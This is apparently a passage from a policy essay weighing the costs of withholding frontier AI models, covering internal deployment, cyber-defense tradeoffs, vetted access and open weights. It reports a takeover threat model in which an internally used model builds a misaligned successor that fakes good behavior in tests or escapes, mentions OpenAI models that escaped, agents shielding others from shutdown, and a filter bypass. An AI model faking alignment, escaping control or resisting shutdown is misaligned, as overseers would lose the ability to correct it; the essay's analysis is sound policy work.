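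*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on moral status. If models have internal states that work like welfare, those states will affect how the models behave, so safety researchers have a reason to study them. But concern for welfare could also make oversight harder. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent that regards shutdown and monitoring as harmful might try to shield other agents from them. Nobody has yet established that concern for welfare leads current models to do this.

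Most of this dispute is about shutting systems down and has little bearing on whether to release them. A system might have its own reason to object to non-release if it wanted to work for people outside the company. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes an argument by the philosopher Moret that restricting an AI system's behavior could harm it by frustrating its goals. The law also frustrates people's goals by restricting what they do. A virologist who badly wants to study Ebola can't handle the virus in an American laboratory until the FBI has checked her background, even if nobody has reason to doubt her intentions.

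## What does withholding cost, and when would a lesser restriction do?

Some safety researchers think withholding a finished model can make a catastrophe more likely, because the developer keeps using the model to build a stronger one while few people outside can see what it does. This risk may matter more than the lost sales and lost usefulness.

The fullest case for this view is *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in the summer of 2026 by the AI Futures Project. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which AI automates AI research. The post gives one person's views and appeared on the group's secondary blog. Reletter's *AI Futures Research Notes* lists Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as the blog's authors.

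### A private model that builds its successor

The post describes an AI takeover in two steps. A company first uses a model internally to automate AI research, and the model produces a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it can and wants to. The takeover happens after the public release, but the successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. If that model was misaligned, or served only a few people at the company, it could give the successor the same goals.

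A safety check before the successor's release would probably come too late. A model capable of taking over might fake good behavior in tests, outmaneuver the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it. In *AI 2027*, the model Agent-4 builds a misaligned successor in late 2027, and the company and the government defer to that successor within months, well before humanity dies out in 2030.

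According to the post, withholding a model widens the gap between internal and public models. This leaves society less time to understand what the best models can do and concentrates power among the few who control them. The author tentatively recommends that a company delay public release only if it also slows development and internal use, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

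Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the OpenAI models that misbehaved in July were versions the public could not use. By June, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was much of the reason.

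The post makes large concessions on misuse. The author thinks withholding helps prevent misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is probably bad in the long run, because society would be less prepared when a much stronger model came out. The author also thinks the best protection against misuse may be to keep public models well behind and let defenders use the better ones, but doubts that companies would have the discipline to do this.

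The argument has its own gap, because releasing a model doesn't stop the company from using it to build a successor. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in February, its staff could still have used the model for research. Release helps only if outsiders notice something alarming and can make the company change course in time. Release also lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which the author calls plausibly the biggest drawback.

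Outsiders can also learn about a model without a general release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) recommends independent audits, mandatory disclosure of performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. *Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the added risk is small if far fewer outsiders than employees have access. The AI Futures post replies that limited access misses most of the benefits. That seems right about public awareness, because people learn most from a model they can use, but too pessimistic about safety research, which a few hundred well-equipped outsiders could do.

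A company can also narrow the gap between its own access and the public's by waiting before it uses a new model for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a later set of proposals, includes an option that would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for that purpose. Another option would reserve about 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers, which would leave less for research.

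Anthropic has taken a small step of this kind. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, reports that on November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The commentary objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the wait, and that Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research.

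The 14 days are also short compared with the 105 days between February 24, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and June 9, when the public got a model of the same class. A 14-day wait would have cut the researchers' head start to 91 days, and a 90-day wait would have cut it to 15.

*The control paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that a dangerous, misaligned model is better released to the public than kept inside a company doing research. The author reasons that disasters are inevitable and that early ones caused by weaker models might alert the world, but admits that the argument depends on an alarmed public making good decisions. The argument also assumes that it takes a disaster to alarm the public, but the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed many people without a new release.

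Concentrated power is a stronger reason for concern, and it applies to governments too. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects officials to gain a little more control over who may use the best models after each security scare, and he would accept considerably more misuse in exchange for wider access. The public criteria and time limits that critics proposed after the Fable 5 shutdown would reduce the danger of concentrated power with little loss of security.

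### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

Two days after the government shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos published an open letter asking it to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026). Stamos said the order had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive research.

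Defenders need exploits to judge how serious a flaw is and to test their repairs, so a ban on writing exploits slows the repairs. In SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the head of one security company complained that policies restrict defenders but not attackers.

The signatories know this work well, but their letter is weaker evidence about how much losing Fable 5 hurt defenders. It says the model's strict filters had become a joke among security experts on launch day. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Mythos 5 was probably the bigger loss, and approved organizations got it back after two weeks.

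Withholding a model from general release can favor defenders if they get it first. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes this as the purpose of Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* similarly urges companies and governments to use a "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread.

The value of a head start depends on how long attackers have to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws. After a general release, defenders fix 300 a month. If only selected partners have the model, they fix 100 a month. One can measure the danger in flaw-months, where one flaw that attackers can find and exploit for one month counts as 1. With *n* flaws open and *r* repairs a month, the total until defenders have fixed everything is

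> *n*² / (2*r*)

Immediate release therefore gives 1,000² / 600, or about 1,667 flaw-months. The table compares this with three ways of withholding the model.

| Policy | When attackers get an equal model | Flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | At once | 1,667 |
| Four-month hold | After four months, on release | 600 |
| Four-month hold | After one month, from a rival | 2,850 |
| Hold that ends when a rival's model appears | After one month | 1,350 |

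A fixed four-month hold does better than immediate release only if attackers have to wait at least about two and a half months for an equal model. By then, the partners have fixed enough flaws to make up for the slower repairs. A hold that ends as soon as attackers get one does better in every case here, though a developer may not find out when that happens.

The number of partners with access also matters. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, partly for fear that it would reach the wrong hands. Such a limit may be worthwhile if it keeps out careless partners, but it slows repairs if it excludes competent ones during the months when repairs do the most good.

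### Why biology differs from hacking

The AI Futures post suggests that biology probably favors attackers more than hacking does, but that refusals work better in biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, although some owners take months to install it. A new virus would keep spreading while scientists developed a vaccine, tested it and made enough doses.

Refusals hinder defenders less in biology than in hacking, where attackers and defenders often ask the same questions. Few doctors or biologists need to know how to make a virus more contagious, so a filter can block such questions without affecting most medical research. The few scientists who do need answers can apply for access.

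A head start helps defenders more against hacking than against biological attacks. A few months of private access let them repair a lot of software, but don't make anyone immune to a new virus. Governments could use the time to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would help but wouldn't stop every attack. For biology, it makes more sense to rely on strong filters for as long as the danger lasts, and to withhold the model if the filters fail.

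### What if a rival offers the same thing?

Withholding a model prevents only attacks that people could not carry out with another model. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

In the hypothetical introduced at the start, releasing the model generally with safeguards led to one successful attack a year. If a rival releases an equally capable model with equal safeguards after three months, the first developer can prevent only about a quarter of an attack on average, however long it withholds its own. If the rival publishes its model's weights, the safeguards no longer hold, and there could be up to ten attacks a year whatever the first developer does.

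The comparison with other models has to be about a particular ability. According to both Anthropic and the open letter, other models could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. But Stamos added that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such results into fully autonomous attacks. The Fable bypass therefore added little risk, but releasing Mythos 5 without filters could have added a lot.

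Rivals also gain customers. The Chinese company Zhipu launched its GLM-5.2 model the day after the Fable shutdown and cited the ban as proof that American models are unreliable. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Zhipu's shares rose 33%, although the company had published no independent test scores. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

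However, the argument that someone else will release it anyway depends on rivals ignoring what the first developer does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, questions a similar assumption about racing to build superintelligent AI. In one example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your side builds it first, 60% if the other side does, and 10% if both go slowly. If you expect the other side to race, you have a reason to race too, but you may do best by going slowly if you expect them to do the same.

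One company's decision to restrict a model could influence others to do the same. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities five months after Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence of influence, because OpenAI's own policy required strong safeguards. Carlsmith notes that a company that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead allows.

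### From filters to a fixed delay

Filters that hand risky requests to a weaker model, like those on Fable 5, are the mildest restriction. They leave the public most of the model's abilities, but they hinder people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. *Model access for third parties* says cybersecurity safeguards have been a huge problem for research on controlling AI.

A developer should go beyond filters if somebody finds an easy, general bypass that gives attackers much more capability than existing tools do, or if outside testers can't confirm that the filters work. GPT-5.5 met the second condition. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. Testers need access to the version the public will get and enough time to attack it.

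Vetted access restricts more, because the developer blocks a whole class of dangerous work for the public, including some requests that are probably harmless, and allows it only for approved users. OpenAI does this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, for security work, and GPT-Rosalind, for the life sciences. Vetted access suits abilities that defenders need when filters can't separate requests by intent.

Vetting creates a new problem because somebody has to choose the users. The June executive order leaves the choice of "trusted partners" to an internal government process. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a project that calls for published criteria and independent assessment. Without such safeguards, a small hospital or a foreign software maker can't tell why it was turned down, and officials can reward companies they like.

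In a staged release, a small group gets the whole model before the public gets any of it. This is justified when a model's abilities have jumped and nobody yet knows whether the public could bypass its filters and get the blocked abilities. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, GPT-5.6 was released to the public on July 9, 13 days after its limited release. A developer should say in advance which test results would end each stage, so that a stage doesn't continue merely because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it.

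During a time-limited delay, testers are the only people outside the company who get the model. To justify this, the company needs evidence that even trusted users could cause serious harm, for example because the model attacks third parties during honest work or because a known flaw has no fix yet. The delay should have a purpose, such as finishing a filter, and should end on a set date unless new evidence justifies extending it. Anthropic is currently withholding some newer models to improve its filters against misuse, but apparently without a fixed end date.

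Even short delays are expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who notes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a four-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it. Delaying release also doesn't prevent theft. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that foreign adversaries have good reason to steal internal models, so a developer that delays a release on security grounds must also protect the weights.

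### Open weights

None of these steps works for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies or stop users from stripping the safeguards. Removing a dangerous ability may not help for long either, since users can train it back in, as Leicht notes. Evidence that a hosted model's safeguards work is therefore almost no evidence that publishing its weights would be safe, so something close to the capability rule makes sense for public weights.

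Even so, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against every dangerous open release. He guessed that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths would come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1 percentage points a year would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so 100,000 deaths would require about 0.3 points, or some worse outbreaks.

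But open release also lets outside researchers study and retrain models freely, and it shows the public what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought these benefits would probably reduce that risk enough to outweigh the deaths. Greenblatt still would not actively campaign for such releases, because the harm was certain and the benefit uncertain, and thought the benefits would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access.

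The comparison depends on very small probabilities. In a world of about 8 billion people, a yearly 1 in 80,000 chance that everyone dies amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year. If open weights lowered the yearly risk of extinction by more than that, they would prevent more deaths than they cause. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and nobody can be sure it is a reduction, since open weights also help people make AI more capable. The expected deaths from open weights are also uncertain, but it is much clearer how they would happen.

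Greenblatt also argued that open release would probably be bad for some models, including those that can copy themselves and survive without human help, those that greatly speed up research on biological weapons, and those that make progress in AI algorithms about 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the best models of late 2026 are near or past that 1.5-times speedup. Greenblatt's argument therefore gives little support to publishing their weights now.

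For weaker models that could still help amateurs, Greenblatt recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and removing dangerous virology data before training. Removing the data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. A developer can also offer the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. The developer would then learn about some of the danger from misuse while it could still switch the model off.
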